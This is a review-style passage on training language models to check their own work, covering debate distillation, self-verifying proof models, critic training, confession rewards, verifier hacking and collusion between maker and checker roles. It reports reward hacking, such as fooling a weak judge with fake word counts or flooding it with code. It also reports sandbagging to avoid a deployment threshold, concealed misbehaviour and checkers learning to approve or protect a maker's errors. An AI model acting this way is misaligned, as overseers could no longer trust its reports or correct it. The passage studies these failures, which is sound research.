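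The experiment shows that changing this feature caused the improvement, but not that disagreement did, because the same change also increased checking and backtracking. Kim and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how much each contributed. It attributed about a fifth of the effect to checking and similar habits, and the rest to a direct effect of the feature. But that split depends on causal assumptions that the intervention didn't test.

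Weakening the surprise feature suppressed conflict, questioning and checking, but accuracy fell by only 3.3 points, to 23.8%. It would probably have fallen further if the model usually relied heavily on internal conflict to get answers right. The feature may work much like the added "Wait" in Tsui's experiments, which made models look again at errors they already knew how to correct.

An internal argument can lead the model to test an attempt that it might otherwise have accepted. It is still a limited check, because all the voices in the argument share the model's blind spots.

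### What happens to errors the whole group makes

If all five copies in a debate accept the division by n − 3 and give the same wrong answer, AgentArk has no correct trace to keep, so the student learns nothing from that question. Filtering out wrong traces stops the student from imitating them, but it also removes the questions where every copy missed the error, which are the ones where the student most needs a better checker.

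A filter on final answers can also let bad reasoning through. If the question asks only for a formula, a solution might divide by n − 3 without justification, reach the right formula anyway, and become an example for the student to imitate.

The number of questions AgentArk's filter removed is unclear. Luo and colleagues list the same 7,473 GSM8K questions for all three of their teacher models, with exactly six traces per question. That would be surprising if the filter had dropped the questions each teacher failed.

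Other methods do without known answers and treat the group's agreement as the target. In *Debate, Train, Evolve* (Srivastava, Bi and colleagues, 2025), copies of a model debate until they agree or run out of rounds, in which case a majority vote decides. The model then trains by reinforcement learning, and a response y of |y| tokens earns

2 × [y gives the group's answer] + 0.5 × (format score) + 0.5 × exp(−|y| / 120).

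The bracket is 1 if the answers match and 0 otherwise. The debate prompt tells each copy to look for errors in its own reasoning and to criticise two others, but the reward doesn't depend on either. The critiques affect training only through the answer the group settles on.

The length term even slightly penalizes written checks. Adding a 120-token check to a 120-token solution lowers the reward by about 0.12, so the check raises expected reward only if it increases the chance of matching the group's answer by more than about six percentage points.

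The method usually improves accuracy. Srivastava and colleagues trained six models and tested each on five benchmarks, and the trained model beat the original in 27 of the 30 cases. In 25, it also beat the three-copy debate. On GSM-Plus, a harder variant of GSM8K, the average gain was 8.92 points. Accuracy fell in some cases, including from 90.7% to 88.3% for Qwen-2.5-7B on GSM8K.

But average accuracy can rise while shared errors get worse. Take a simple case in which each problem has two possible answers, three copies vote independently, and the student learns to answer as the vote would. If one copy is right with probability p, the vote is right with probability

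3p² − 2p³,

which is higher than p when p is above one half and lower when p is below it. Suppose the model is right 70% of the time on eight problems and 20% of the time on two that fall in a blind spot.

| Stage | Eight ordinary problems | Two blind-spot problems | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 20% | 60% |
| After one round | 78% | 10% | 65% |
| After two rounds | 88% | 3% | 71% |

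A developer who looks only at the average sees steady progress and misses that the model has nearly stopped giving the right answer to the two problems it had usually gotten wrong. In real debates, the copies also influence one another, and a good argument from one copy can sometimes overturn a wrong majority. But Srivastava and colleagues found that smaller models often gave up right answers for wrong ones that another copy stated confidently. Like the vote on those two problems, this favors wrong answers.

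*Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* introduces Multi-Agent Consensus Alignment, which trains a model to prefer the reasoning of the debate's majority to that of the minority. This worked better than rewarding agreement with the consensus. When the model worked alone, its accuracy rose by 21.5% on MathQA, a set of mathematics questions. It also improved on benchmarks outside the training data, so the majority must often have been a good guide.

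But a checker is sometimes useful because it disagrees with the majority. If four copies accept step 14 and a fifth shows that it fails for n = 3, this method would treat the fifth copy's reasoning as an example to avoid, unless that reasoning changes enough of the other copies' answers during the debate.

The trained models also became 27.6% more self-consistent on GSM8K, meaning that repeated attempts agreed more often. This is useful when the common answer is right. But most of the independence between copies came from variation between samples, so a second attempt by a more consistent model is probably a weaker check.

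### Revising an answer without finding the fault

A model can also be trained directly on disagreements. In *Learning from Self-Debate*, a model answers a problem eight times, then reads two of those answers, one of them presented as another agent's. It must list the conflicts between them, criticise the reasoning, and keep or change its answer. The reward is +1 if the final answer is right and −1 if it is wrong. The best version pairs the most common answer with the second most common, so the two always disagree.

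The paper explains the expected benefit by adding a "private critique" to the model of belief that Choi and colleagues used. In the earlier example, an agent gave the right answer a weight of 3 out of 5, read five answers of which three were right on average, and ended where it began, at 3/5. Now suppose the agent's own critique adds 2 more units of weight, of which 1.8 go to the right answer on average. The expected belief becomes

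(3 + 3 + 1.8) / (5 + 5 + 2) = 0.65.

A critique that divided its weight in the same proportions as the agent's existing belief would add only 1.2 to the right answer and leave the belief at 0.6. Debate therefore helps on average when critique puts a larger share of its weight on the right answer than the agent's existing belief does. The benefit shrinks in later rounds because the same critique is added to a larger total.

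The training worked well by the usual measures. With Qwen3-8B-Base, average accuracy after one round of debate among five copies was 61.6%, compared with 53.6% for a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. Single answers were also more accurate, at 56.3% compared with 52.7%, so some of the benefit remained without debate.

Unlike AgentArk's experiments, this study also measured the quality of the critiques. A judge model scored the debate responses of Qwen3-4B-Base out of 9, and the average rose from 3.17 to 3.74. Copies of the model changed a wrong answer to a right one in 9.4% of cases, up from 5.3%, and a right answer to a wrong one in 2.2%, down from 3.3%.

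However, the revisions improved more than the critiques did. On the AIME 2024 competition problems, changes from wrong to right rose from 4.7% to 10.7%, while the critiques' correctness score rose only from 0.46 to 0.47 out of 3. This is a rough comparison, with only 30 problems, but it fits the reward, which depends on the final answer and not on the criticism. A model can learn to recognise the better of two solutions without being able to explain what is wrong with the other.

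The training also skips problems on which all eight attempts fail, because they provide no contrast between right and wrong answers. So here too, the model gets no practice on the errors it always makes.

The gap between finding errors and correcting them is clearer in Qiu and Agarwal (2026), *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*. They studied a method in which the teacher and student start as copies of one model, but the teacher also sees a worked solution. The student writes an answer, and the teacher supplies a preferred next token at every point. In principle, the teacher should be able to show the student where it went wrong.

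The worked solution helped the teacher solve problems. On hard problems that Qwen3-4B had failed in 12 earlier attempts, the solution raised its accuracy from 1.1% to 64.2%. When it continued from a partial solution that contained an error, it recovered 88.5% of the time with the worked solution and 66.0% without it.

Yet when Qiu and Agarwal asked the teacher whether a partial solution was correct so far, it flagged only 13.0% to 25.5% of the faulty ones, depending on the model's size. The two larger models did worse with the worked solution than without it. Between 3% and 21% of the replies were unreadable and counted as wrong. This makes the results look somewhat worse than they should, but it can't explain why the teacher missed at least 74.5% of the faulty solutions.

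This is probably because the teacher can solve the problem from the worked solution and ignore where the student went wrong. A model with a correct proof to consult could abandon the argument at step 14 and write a valid ending without identifying the division by zero. AgentArk's traces of corrected mistakes may have the same weakness, because a copy that changes its answer after reading four others may have just adopted their solution without finding its own error.

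Training on corrections didn't close the gap. Qiu and Agarwal trained students to predict verified corrections, but none of the variants made a student better at recovering from errors on its own, and more of this training sometimes reduced its accuracy elsewhere. This pilot result partly conflicts with Tsui's finding that Llama models corrected themselves far more often after training on 600,000 of DeepSeek's reasoning traces. The much larger amount of data might explain the difference. It could also matter that DeepSeek's traces record complete attempts, including how the model came to doubt a step.

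The audit also included a control that AgentArk's main experiments lack, a teacher without access to the solution. Gains were largest when the teacher reasoned at length and the student didn't. In that setting, students whose teacher saw only the problem did better than students whose teacher also saw the solution, by 1.4, 15.2 and 8.6 points for the three model sizes (the smallest difference could be chance). The students were learning mostly from the teacher's longer reasoning, and the teacher's access to the solution contributed little. Better results after training on debates could likewise come from something other than the debate.

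### Which errors the student inherits

A student can also learn a teacher's mistakes. In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave teachers a known fault and tracked whether students picked it up. They fine-tuned each teacher to end an eight-item list one item early in about a fifth of its outputs, a mistake the students almost never made.

The result depended on the training method. When students trained on the teacher's text, their error rate rose by 19 to 23 points, so they copied the fault at about the teacher's rate. AgentArk's two imitation methods also train students on the teacher's text. Its answer filter removes mistakes that change the final answer, but a bad habit that leaves the answer unchanged would probably pass easily to the student.

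Li and colleagues mainly studied on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own text and the teacher grades every token. Training then reduces a distance between the teacher's probabilities q and the student's probabilities p. The distance, the KL divergence, comes in two forms:

forward: Σ q log(q / p)

reverse: Σ p log(p / q)

The forward and reverse forms are both zero when the student matches the teacher, but they differ greatly in how strongly they push on rare choices. The reverse form weights each option by the student's own probability, so an option the student hardly ever takes has almost no influence. Suppose the teacher ends the list early 20% of the time and the student does so 0.07% of the time. Ignoring the learning rate, the push towards this error is about 0.4 per visit under the forward form and 0.008 under the reverse form.

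In the experiments, forward training raised the students' error rate by 13 to 23 points within 42 steps, while reverse training raised it by less than 0.05. Li and colleagues then made the reverse form's push as strong as the forward form's at the point where the list could end, changing nothing else. The students picked up the error, which is strong evidence that the size of the push accounts for the difference. The formula behind these numbers correctly predicts the direction and the final error rate, but not how fast the error spreads.

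Reverse training delays an error that is new to the student but doesn't reliably block it. With five times as many steps, three of eight Qwen3 runs acquired the error. Reverse training also gives little protection against errors the student already makes. Qwen3 students that started with the error in 0.11% of their outputs reached at least half the teacher's rate within the original 42 steps.

That exception matters for distilling a debate when the debaters and the student are versions of one model. The student then already makes many of the teacher's mistakes at some rate, so these shared mistakes pass to it most readily. The same reasoning should apply to good habits. Under reverse training, a student that almost never tries n = 3 would be slow to learn the habit from a teacher that often does, however useful it is. This is an extrapolation, because Li and colleagues injected only faults,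 mostly simple ones at a single decision.

Routine tests can also miss an inherited fault. Developers often evaluate a model by having it always choose the most likely token. A mistake with a 20% chance won't appear in such a test if the correct token is more likely, but it would appear in about a fifth of outputs sampled in ordinary use. Li and colleagues found this with Qwen3 and recommend also testing distilled models on sampled outputs.

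A verifier removes many of the teacher's errors, but not the ones it shares with the teacher. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed this with image generators in *What to Practice and What to Trust*. Their teacher had learned to position objects through reinforcement learning, using a rule that compares the objects' bounding boxes. When a prompt asked for one object "on top of" another, the teacher often drew the upper one floating in mid-air. A verifier that also compared boxes accepted these pictures because the upper box was in the right place.

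Training on pictures the checker had accepted improved students' scores on new prompts about counting and position. These students scored 90.5%, compared with 84.8% for students trained on the teacher's first attempts and 85.4% for the teacher itself.

On prompts that required physical contact, the students got worse as the share of training pictures with floating objects rose. When that share was 9.8%, accuracy on contact was 13.8 points lower than when a better verifier had chosen the pictures. Filtering with the box checker caused this harm when the pictures came from the teacher, but not when they came from another source. The harm therefore arose because the teacher tended to make an error that the checker missed.

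Pictures of floating objects are very different from proofs, and the checker here was a fixed rule rather than a copy of the teacher. But the same thing could happen when copies of one model write and check the traces for a student. The checker would remove the errors it can recognise, and the student would learn from the remaining traces, including the divisions by n − 3 that neither copy flagged. A test of overall accuracy could still show a clear improvement, as it did for the image generators.

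## Rewarding one network for both answering and checking

A developer can reward a model directly for finding faults, instead of training it on transcripts chosen for their final answers and hoping it learns to look for faults. According to the reward argument, this can keep a checker effective even when the same network produces the answers. Several groups have tried it since late 2025, with fairly encouraging results for errors the model could find if it looked, but weaker results for errors it doesn't recognise.

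### A mathematics model that marks its own proofs

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained one model both to write mathematical proofs and to grade them. They did this partly because their proof generator, when asked to write and assess a proof in a single reply, tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. The generator could still improve a proof after receiving outside feedback that identified the problem.

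They built the verifier first. Mathematicians gave model-written proofs a mark of 1 if complete and rigorous, 0.5 if sound apart from minor errors or omissions, and 0 if fatally flawed. The verifier read a problem and a proof, listed the issues it found, and gave its own mark s′. Its reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s was the mathematician's mark.

A verifier can earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right mark for an invented reason. Experts therefore also scored the verifier's reports, and Shao and colleagues used those scores to train a "meta-verifier", which judges whether the reported issues are real and justify the mark. Multiplying the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score raised the average quality of its reports from 0.85 to 0.96 without making its marks less accurate. The meta-verifier also measured that quality, so part of the rise may come from the verifier learning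 what the meta-verifier accepts.

The generator then learned to write a proof followed by an assessment in the verifier's format. Its reward was

R = 0.76 s + 0.24 m (1 − |s′ − s|).

Here, s is the verifier's mark for the proof, s′ is the generator's mark for the same proof, and m is the meta-verifier's mark for the assessment. A reply in the wrong format gets a reward of zero. The table uses m = 1, the highest possible value.

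| Verifier's mark for the proof | Generator's own mark | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |

Suppose the generator writes the forty-step proof that divides by zero in step 14, and the verifier scores it 0. The generator then gets a reward of 0.24 if it admits the flaw and 0 if it praises the proof. It could get up to 1 by repairing the flaw, so it gains most by looking for problems before it finishes.

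The last row of the table also applies to a flawed proof that the verifier wrongly passes. A generator that detects the flaw and marks its proof 0 earns 0.76, but it would have earned 1 by giving the proof full marks. Let q be the probability that the verifier gives a fatally flawed proof full marks, and suppose it otherwise gives the proof 0. Admitting the flaw then earns 0.24(1 − q) + 0.76q on average, and claiming full marks earns q. The difference is 0.24(1 − 2q), so admitting the flaw earns more only if the verifier catches it more than half the time. If the verifier usually misses that kind of flaw, the same reward trains the generator not to report it.

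### How much of this was one network

The two roles shared weights almost from the beginning. The generator started from the verifier's weights, and from the second round of training on, each new verifier started from a model that combined both skills. At the end, a single model both wrote and checked the contest proofs.

During training, however, a verifier that ran separately and had learned from human experts marked the generator's proofs. In the last two rounds, an automatic procedure replaced human marking entirely. The verifier examined each new proof many times, and the meta-verification step tested every issue the verifier reported. A proof received a low mark if enough of these reports were confirmed, and a mark of 1 if no verification attempt found a legitimate issue.

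Shao and colleagues report that the automatic marks agreed well with expert judgement. But if the verifier never detects a certain kind of unjustified division, the procedure labels a proof with that error as correct, and the next verifier is trained on that label.

For each contest problem, the model wrote 64 proofs, checked each of them 64 times, and used the reports to write better versions, for up to 16 rounds. Human experts graded the best proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit on another. On the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90.

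The fully solved problems passed all 64 checks, and on the others the model typically identified the real issues in its proofs. This is good evidence that a network can check its own finished proofs well enough to be useful, but it comes from only 24 problems and a very large amount of checking. Shao and colleagues don't report how often a single check catches a flaw, or how the same model would have done without the 0.24 for self-assessment. The prompt may also have helped, because it includes the marking rules and a warning that the worst response is a wrong solution presented as correct.

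### Better judgement or more suspicion

*Stepwise Think-Critique* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025) directly compares training with and without a reward for checking, on a much smaller scale. Its model has 1.5 billion parameters and writes a short critique and a verdict after every step of its reasoning. The model first imitated about 5,000 solutions with critiques by GPT-5. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for right answers and, in one version, also for a final verdict that correctly judged its answer. This second reward applied only to the words of the critiques.

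| Training | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Sound steps accepted | Faulty steps caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 98.8% | 11.4% | 94.3% | 31.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, no critique reward | 95.7% | 21.2% | 93.9% | 31.6% |
| Reinforcement learning with critique reward | 89.8% | 42.6% | 85.1% | 57.3% |

The model that had only imitated critiques approved nearly everything, which fits the weak checking that other models learned from transcripts. Rewarding right answers hardly changed how many faulty steps it caught. With the critique reward it caught about twice as many wrong answers as without it, and the improvement carried over to individual steps, although the reward covered only the final verdict. (GPT-5-mini labelled the steps, and agreed with known answers about 90% of the time in a separate test.)

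Part of this gain came from the model objecting more readily, since the share of right answers it rejected also rose, from 4.3% to 10.2%. A rough calculation can separate this effect from better judgement. It assumes that the model objects whenever its suspicion of an answer passes a threshold, and that suspicion follows two bell curves of equal width, one for right answers and one for wrong ones. Lowering the threshold until the model rejected 10.2% of right answers would have raised the share of wrong answers caught from 21.2% to about 36%, with no improvement in judgement. The same calculation for steps gives about 51%. On these assumptions, more than two thirds of the improvement came from objecting more readily and the rest from better judgement.

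A model that can recognise an error but approves it anyway should become more suspicious, much as Tsui's models corrected more errors after an added "Wait". But the reward did less to teach the model about errors it couldn't recognise.

Catching more errors didn't improve the answers much, if at all. The trained model was right 48.4% of the time when it wrote critiques and 48.5% when prompted to leave them out. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore switch the critiques off to save computation, losing the warnings about errors.

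Xu and colleagues also compared their model with seven separate models that score reasoning steps. They scored each one by the harmonic mean of the share of sound steps it accepted and the share of faulty steps it caught, which is low if either share is low. The single model averaged 67.4%. The best separate checker reached 65.9%, even with its threshold tuned on each benchmark. So a merged model can check at least as well as the available separate ones. But most of the separate checkers had trained on longer steps than those in this test, and the experiment covers one small model and one training run.

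In the second stage, Xu and colleagues switched between the two rewards every 40 steps to reduce the conflict between the changes each reward made to the shared weights.

### A separate critic against a model that corrects itself

*Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses separate networks for the maker and the checker, both built from the same base model, and trains only the checker. It compares this setup with SCoRe, an earlier method that trains one model to correct its own answers. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH, a set of competition problems. The last column shows how often each system correctly judged whether the first answer was right.

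| Arrangement | Final accuracy | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| One model that corrects itself (SCoRe) | 56.5% | 72.5% |
| Separate critic, imitation only | 51.8% | 67.6% |
| Separate critic, rewarded through the maker's revision (Retroformer) | 52.3% | 68.0% |
| Separate critic, rewarded through the maker's revision (CTRL) | 53.9% | 71.4% |
| Separate critic, also rewarded for its verdicts (Critique-RL) | 58.4% | 85.2% |

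Between the first and last rows, the separate checker leads the single model by 12.7 points on verdicts, but its direct reward for correct verdicts seems to explain more of that lead than the second network does. The other three critics were also separate but lacked that reward, and none of them judged better than the single model. This is roughly what the reward argument predicts.

The two systems differed in too many ways for the comparison to settle the matter. Xi and colleagues gave SCoRe the same training data, but they describe a direct reward for verdicts only for their own critic. Their system also had a second network, and its maker was frozen and probably weaker than the one SCoRe trained. Each system judged its own maker's answers, so the two were judging different answers. A single model rewarded directly for its verdicts would have been the natural control.

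The experiments also show why rewarding a critic through the maker's revision works badly. When Xi and colleagues rewarded the critic for each correct revised answer, it became too cautious, protecting right answers but doing little to fix wrong ones. When they instead gave 1 point for turning a wrong answer into a right one and 0.2 for keeping a right one, the critic became too aggressive. In both cases it got better at judging one kind of answer and worse at judging the other. The final system first trains the critic on verdicts, then adds the reward for successful revisions.

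A separate critic can also check makers it never trained with. Xi and colleagues used their 7-billion-parameter critic on answers from the much larger Qwen2.5-72B. That model got 79.1% of one set of mathematics problems right, so a critic that approved everything would have scored the same. The three less effective critics barely beat that, scoring between 79.4% and 80.6%, while the one with the direct reward reached 89.2%.

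On TheoremQA, a harder set that includes physics and finance, the large model got only 21.4% of the answers right. The less effective critics judged 21% to 23% of its answers correctly, and the best critic judged 46.6% correctly, so the best one must have caught between 32% and 59% of the wrong answers. Training on one maker's errors therefore helped the critic catch another's, but it still missed many.

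### Credit for being right where the makers fail

A checker is most useful when it is right and the models it checks are wrong. *MADA-RL* (Pulici, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tries to build this into the training signal. In its cooperative form of debate, three generators answer a mathematics problem, and three critics then read those answers and give their own. All six share one frozen 1.5-billion-parameter model, but they are not a single network, because each has its own adapter, a small set of added weights about 1% the size of the model.

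Apart from a term that favours short answers, the signal for a critic is

2(c − g),

where c is 1 if the critic is right and 0 if it is wrong, and g is the share of generators that were right. A critic that is right when all three generators fail scores 2. If all three were right too, it scores 0.

This changes the incentive less than it appears to. For any given problem, g is the same whatever the critic writes, so a right answer always scores 2 more than a wrong one. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, subtracting a number that doesn't depend on the response leaves the average direction of training unchanged. It can make learning steadier or noisier, and may have other effects in a real algorithm. Multiplying the reward by the share of generators that failed would change the incentive more, by making a right answer worth more on problems where more generators failed.

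The measured effect was small. The critics corrected the generators' consensus on 19.6% of questions, compared with 16.9% to 19.3% for other models in the same protocol. This rate also depends on the generators, since stronger ones leave fewer errors to correct. Without the subtraction, accuracy fell by 0.8 points, which could be chance.

Without the critics, the system also lost most of its gain over the original model. The full protocol was 2.0 points more accurate than the original model (41.9% against 39.9%), but the generators alone were only 0.6 points more accurate. This is unsurprising, because the generators were trained before the critics existed and so learned nothing from them. Pulici and colleagues suggest distilling the debate into one model to reduce computation, but they haven't tested whether that model would still make the critics' corrections.

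### A separate reward for confessing

In all these systems, the checker judges whether an answer is right. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method for checking whether a model followed its instructions. After the model answers, a system message prompts it for a second output, the confession. The confession lists the instructions the model should have followed, reports whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the answer.

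A model that cheats on a task and then confesses therefore keeps any reward from the cheating and gets another for the confession. This makes the incentives nearly independent, but the other two kinds of independence are absent, because the same weights produce the confession in the same conversation, with the answer and the reasoning in view.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks that tempt models to misbehave. On average, the model failed to comply and then failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases. Those cases include ones where the model complied, so the share of misbehavior that went unreported is higher. The model would have concealed or overlooked 8.8% of its misbehavior if it had misbehaved in half the cases, and 22% if it had misbehaved in a fifth of them.

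One experiment tested what happens when the judge is easy to fool. The model had to write sentences with set numbers of words, and a weaker model that was bad at counting scored both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to fool the judge by printing "(12)" after a sentence that didn't have twelve words. Over training, the judge scored its answers higher while their true accuracy fell. But the confessions became more honest, and by the end the model admitted nearly every failure.

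*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu et al., 2026) explains the difference by how easy each task is. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard problem properly and a 50% chance of fooling the judge. Cheating on the answer then gets more reward on average. A lie in the confession might also fool the judge half the time, but the model can easily prove that it cheated by showing how. If the judge accepts a true confession more than half the time, confessing truthfully gets more reward on average than lying. As in critique and debate, the judge also has only one named fault to check.

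The training made the most difference where something had gone wrong. Barak and colleagues compared confessions from before and after the training, and found that the trained model was more likely to report bad behaviour as a failure instead of saying it wasn't sure. Results seemed to get worse on a test of sandbagging, which means doing badly on purpose. Most of those cases were borderline ones in which the model admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't say it was trying to avoid a threshold that would have blocked its deployment.

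They also see a possible advantage in sharing weights. While confessing, the model can draw on the internal values it computed when it wrote the answer, much as Irving and colleagues proposed for debaters. A separate monitor that only reads the text can't do this. But as of January 2026, they had not tested whether a model's confessions are more accurate about its own answers than about another model's. They also warn that a model may answer honestly about the instructions on its list and still leave out a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

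### Hiding an error and not seeing it

According to OpenAI, almost all the failures to confess happened because the model was confused by ambiguous instructions or hadn't realised that it had made a mistake. This supports a distinction between hiding an error and not seeing it. A maker might write "for n large enough" in step 9 knowing that it couldn't handle the small cases. A reward for honesty gives it a reason to admit this. But a maker that believes the division by n − 3 is always valid can honestly state in its confession that step 14 is correct.

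The distinction is hard to apply because someone reading a failed confession has to infer what the model knew, and skilful concealment would look a lot like confusion. The experiments were also fairly small, and OpenAI presents them as a proof of concept.

Even so, the distinction between hiding an error and failing to see it helps show where the reward argument and the blind-spot argument each apply. Leniency towards one's own work is closer to hiding, because the model could recognise the error but doesn't report it. A second reward can change that within a single network, and the results for confessions and stepwise critiques suggest that it often does. A model that lacks the relevant knowledge fails to see the error, which affects both its answer and its confession.

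Unlike a reward for honesty, a reward based on outside facts can penalise a model for approving an error that it sincerely failed to notice. Such facts include the known answers that Xu and colleagues used and the expert marks used to train DeepSeek's verifier. Training can then reinforce the attempts in which the model happened to object, but it can't help with errors that the model never objects to. The stepwise model still approved 57% of its wrong answers after training.

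### When the maker learns to fool the checker

A maker trained against a checker can also learn which errors the checker accepts. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) analyses how this can raise the average reward while performance falls. Suppose 50 out of 100 answers are right, 10 are wrong but accepted, and 40 are rejected, so the average reward is 60%. If further training leads to 30 right answers, 50 accepted errors and 20 rejections, the reward rises to 80% while accuracy drops from 50% to 30%.

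This happens when language models act as judges. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models were trained on medical and scientific questions, with a verifier awarding points for answers that met listed criteria. When the verifier was GPT-4o-mini, a small model, its scores rose sharply, but a reference panel's scores rose much less and then levelled off. In the medical tests, the share of newly awarded points that the panel rejected rose from about 39% to about 64%. A stronger verifier reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

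During training experiments for *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, an agent learned the crude trick of filling its messages with increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the judge and led it to pass bad work. Adding a style check stopped this.

Some flaws in a checker are harmless. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model against seven verifiers, each with a deliberate flaw, while an exact verifier scored every attempt for comparison. Flaws that preserved the ranking of the attempts did no harm, and one of the verifiers with such a flaw was a language model. This makes sense for methods like AgentArk's, which score each attempt relative to the others. But a checker that ranks a confident wrong proof above an honest incomplete one trains the model to prefer the wrong proof.

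An experiment from October 2026 shows how badly this can go when the checker stays fixed. In *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models*, Han, Hu and Liu (2026) trained a small model that refines all the words of an answer together instead of writing them one at a time. The checker was a copy of the model's network with an added part, the head, that estimated the probability that an answer was right. The checker gave no written criticism, and the model learned to raise this estimate on the Game of 24.

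In one run, Han and colleagues kept retraining the critic head on the maker's latest attempts, which a program had marked as right or wrong. The maker's accuracy rose from 44.0% to a peak of 58.2% and ended at 57.5%. In the other run, they kept the critic frozen, and the maker's accuracy peaked at 49.3% and then fell to 0.5%, while the critic's estimated chance of success approached 100%.

Both runs began with the same critic, whose estimates had a correlation of 0.93 with the actual results before the maker's training started. A developer who tested the critic only on that fixed set of attempts would have had no warning of the collapse. Retraining wasn't always enough. Three critics that started with less accurate estimates also had their heads retrained, and their makers still ended between 4.1% and 13.4%.

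Training could calculate exactly how to change this maker's answer to raise the critic's estimate, which is an unusually direct way to exploit a critic. Ordinary reinforcement learning supplies only a score for each attempt, so the collapse might be slower or less complete with a written critique. The refreshed critic also depended on a program that checked whether four numbers made 24, and no equally reliable program exists for marking ordinary written proofs. DeepSeek also refreshed its verifier between rounds, but in the last two rounds the new labels came from the verifier's own repeated judgements.

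## Whether the roles come to agree instead of checking each other

A maker that learns to fool a frozen checker is still working against it. When training updates both roles, they can also stop opposing each other. If one network writes the forty-step proof and then approves it despite the error in step 14, an observer might suspect collusion, but there are more ordinary explanations.

### Three kinds of agreement

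A joint miss, where an error gets past both the maker and the checker, can have three causes. The most mundane is a shared mistake, where neither role recognizes that the divisor could be zero. Another is learned approval, where the checker could find the error but has learned to pass the maker's work because doing so is rewarded. The most worrying is protection, where the checker finds the error and hides it because reporting it would harm the maker. All three produce the same joint miss, so telling them apart requires changing something and seeing whether the verdict changes.

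| Cause | Hide who wrote the proof | Retrain the checker with a reward for real faults | Ask the checker about step 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared mistake | Still misses the error | Mostly still misses it | Sincerely defends the step |
| Learned approval | Still passes the proof | Starts to report the error | Probably admits the error |
| Protection | Reports the error more often | May go on hiding it | Probably denies the error |

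These are predictions, and real cases may mix the causes. Hiding the author's name also fails if the checker recognises the maker's style.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, hid the authors of answers in cooperative debates. Five copies of a model each read one other copy's answer. When the two answers differed, the researchers counted how often a copy switched to the other's answer (conformity) and how often it kept its own (obstinacy). They extended the model of belief behind their martingale theorem so that it matters who gave an answer. The gap between the two rates is then

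conformity − obstinacy = [(b_peer − b_own) + (w_peer − w_own)] / B.

Here b is the weight the copy already gave each answer, w is the weight it adds because of who gave the answer, and B is the total weight after the update. Removing the labels "self" and "peer" makes the two w terms equal, so any remaining gap between the two answers' total weights must come from the copy's existing beliefs, b. If the copies are identical, the b terms should also cancel on average.

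For Qwen2.5-32B on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, removing the labels that showed who wrote each answer cut the gap from 0.608 to 0.024. Nearly all of the model's deference came from the label, which may help explain why debating copies so often end up unanimous on a wrong answer. These copies were revising answers, not judging finished work, and the models are old, but hiding the author is still an easy test to run.

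Reading the agents' messages is less reliable. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum*, define collusion by the harm it does. A coalition colludes to degree Δ if its choices leave the score that the whole group is supposed to maximise at least Δ below what the group achieves in normal operation. When the researchers compared messages with actions, they found "collusion on paper", in which agents planned to collude but often chose harmless actions.

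A lower score alone doesn't show that the roles have come to agree instead of checking each other. Two honest checkers that both miss an error in step 14 also lower the score, so the comparison group must have the same blind spots.

### What each reward favours

To see how a checker can learn to approve proofs, suppose it either approves a proof or objects to it, and the judge accepts every approved proof. When the checker objects, the judge rejects a flawed proof 90% of the time, because there is a real fault to look at, and a sound proof 20% of the time, because it believes the invented fault.

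The table shows the checker's average reward under three rules. Under a shared reward, both roles get 1 when the judge accepts the proof. Under an opposed reward, the maker gets 1 when the judge accepts the proof, and the checker gets 1 when the judge rejects it. This game is constant-sum, which gives the same incentives as zero-sum. Under a reward for accuracy, the checker gets 1 when its own verdict is right.

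| Proof | Checker's verdict | Shared reward | Opposed reward | Reward for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | Approves | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Flawed | Objects | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Sound | Approves | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sound | Objects | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |

With a shared reward, the checker gets a higher reward for approving than for rejecting, whether the proof is sound or flawed, so it has no incentive to read the proof. The maker then gets a reward of 1 for any proof and gains nothing by repairing step 14. The roles can reach this outcome without proposing a deal or being aware of each other.

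With opposed rewards, the checker earns nothing by approving, so it objects to every proof. The maker then earns an average of 0.8 for a sound proof and 0.1 for a flawed one, so it does best by writing sound proofs. It has this incentive only because the judge accepts objections to real faults more often than invented ones. If the judge accepted both equally often, the maker would gain nothing by correcting a flawed proof. Rewarding the checker for accuracy would stop the invented objections, but it requires knowing which proofs are flawed, and debate is meant for cases where nobody knows that.

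An opposed reward also can't give a model knowledge it lacks. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, propose that debate helps when the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In one set of tests, their critic and judge shared a base model, so they differed little in skill and the results were consistent with the idea but did not confirm it.

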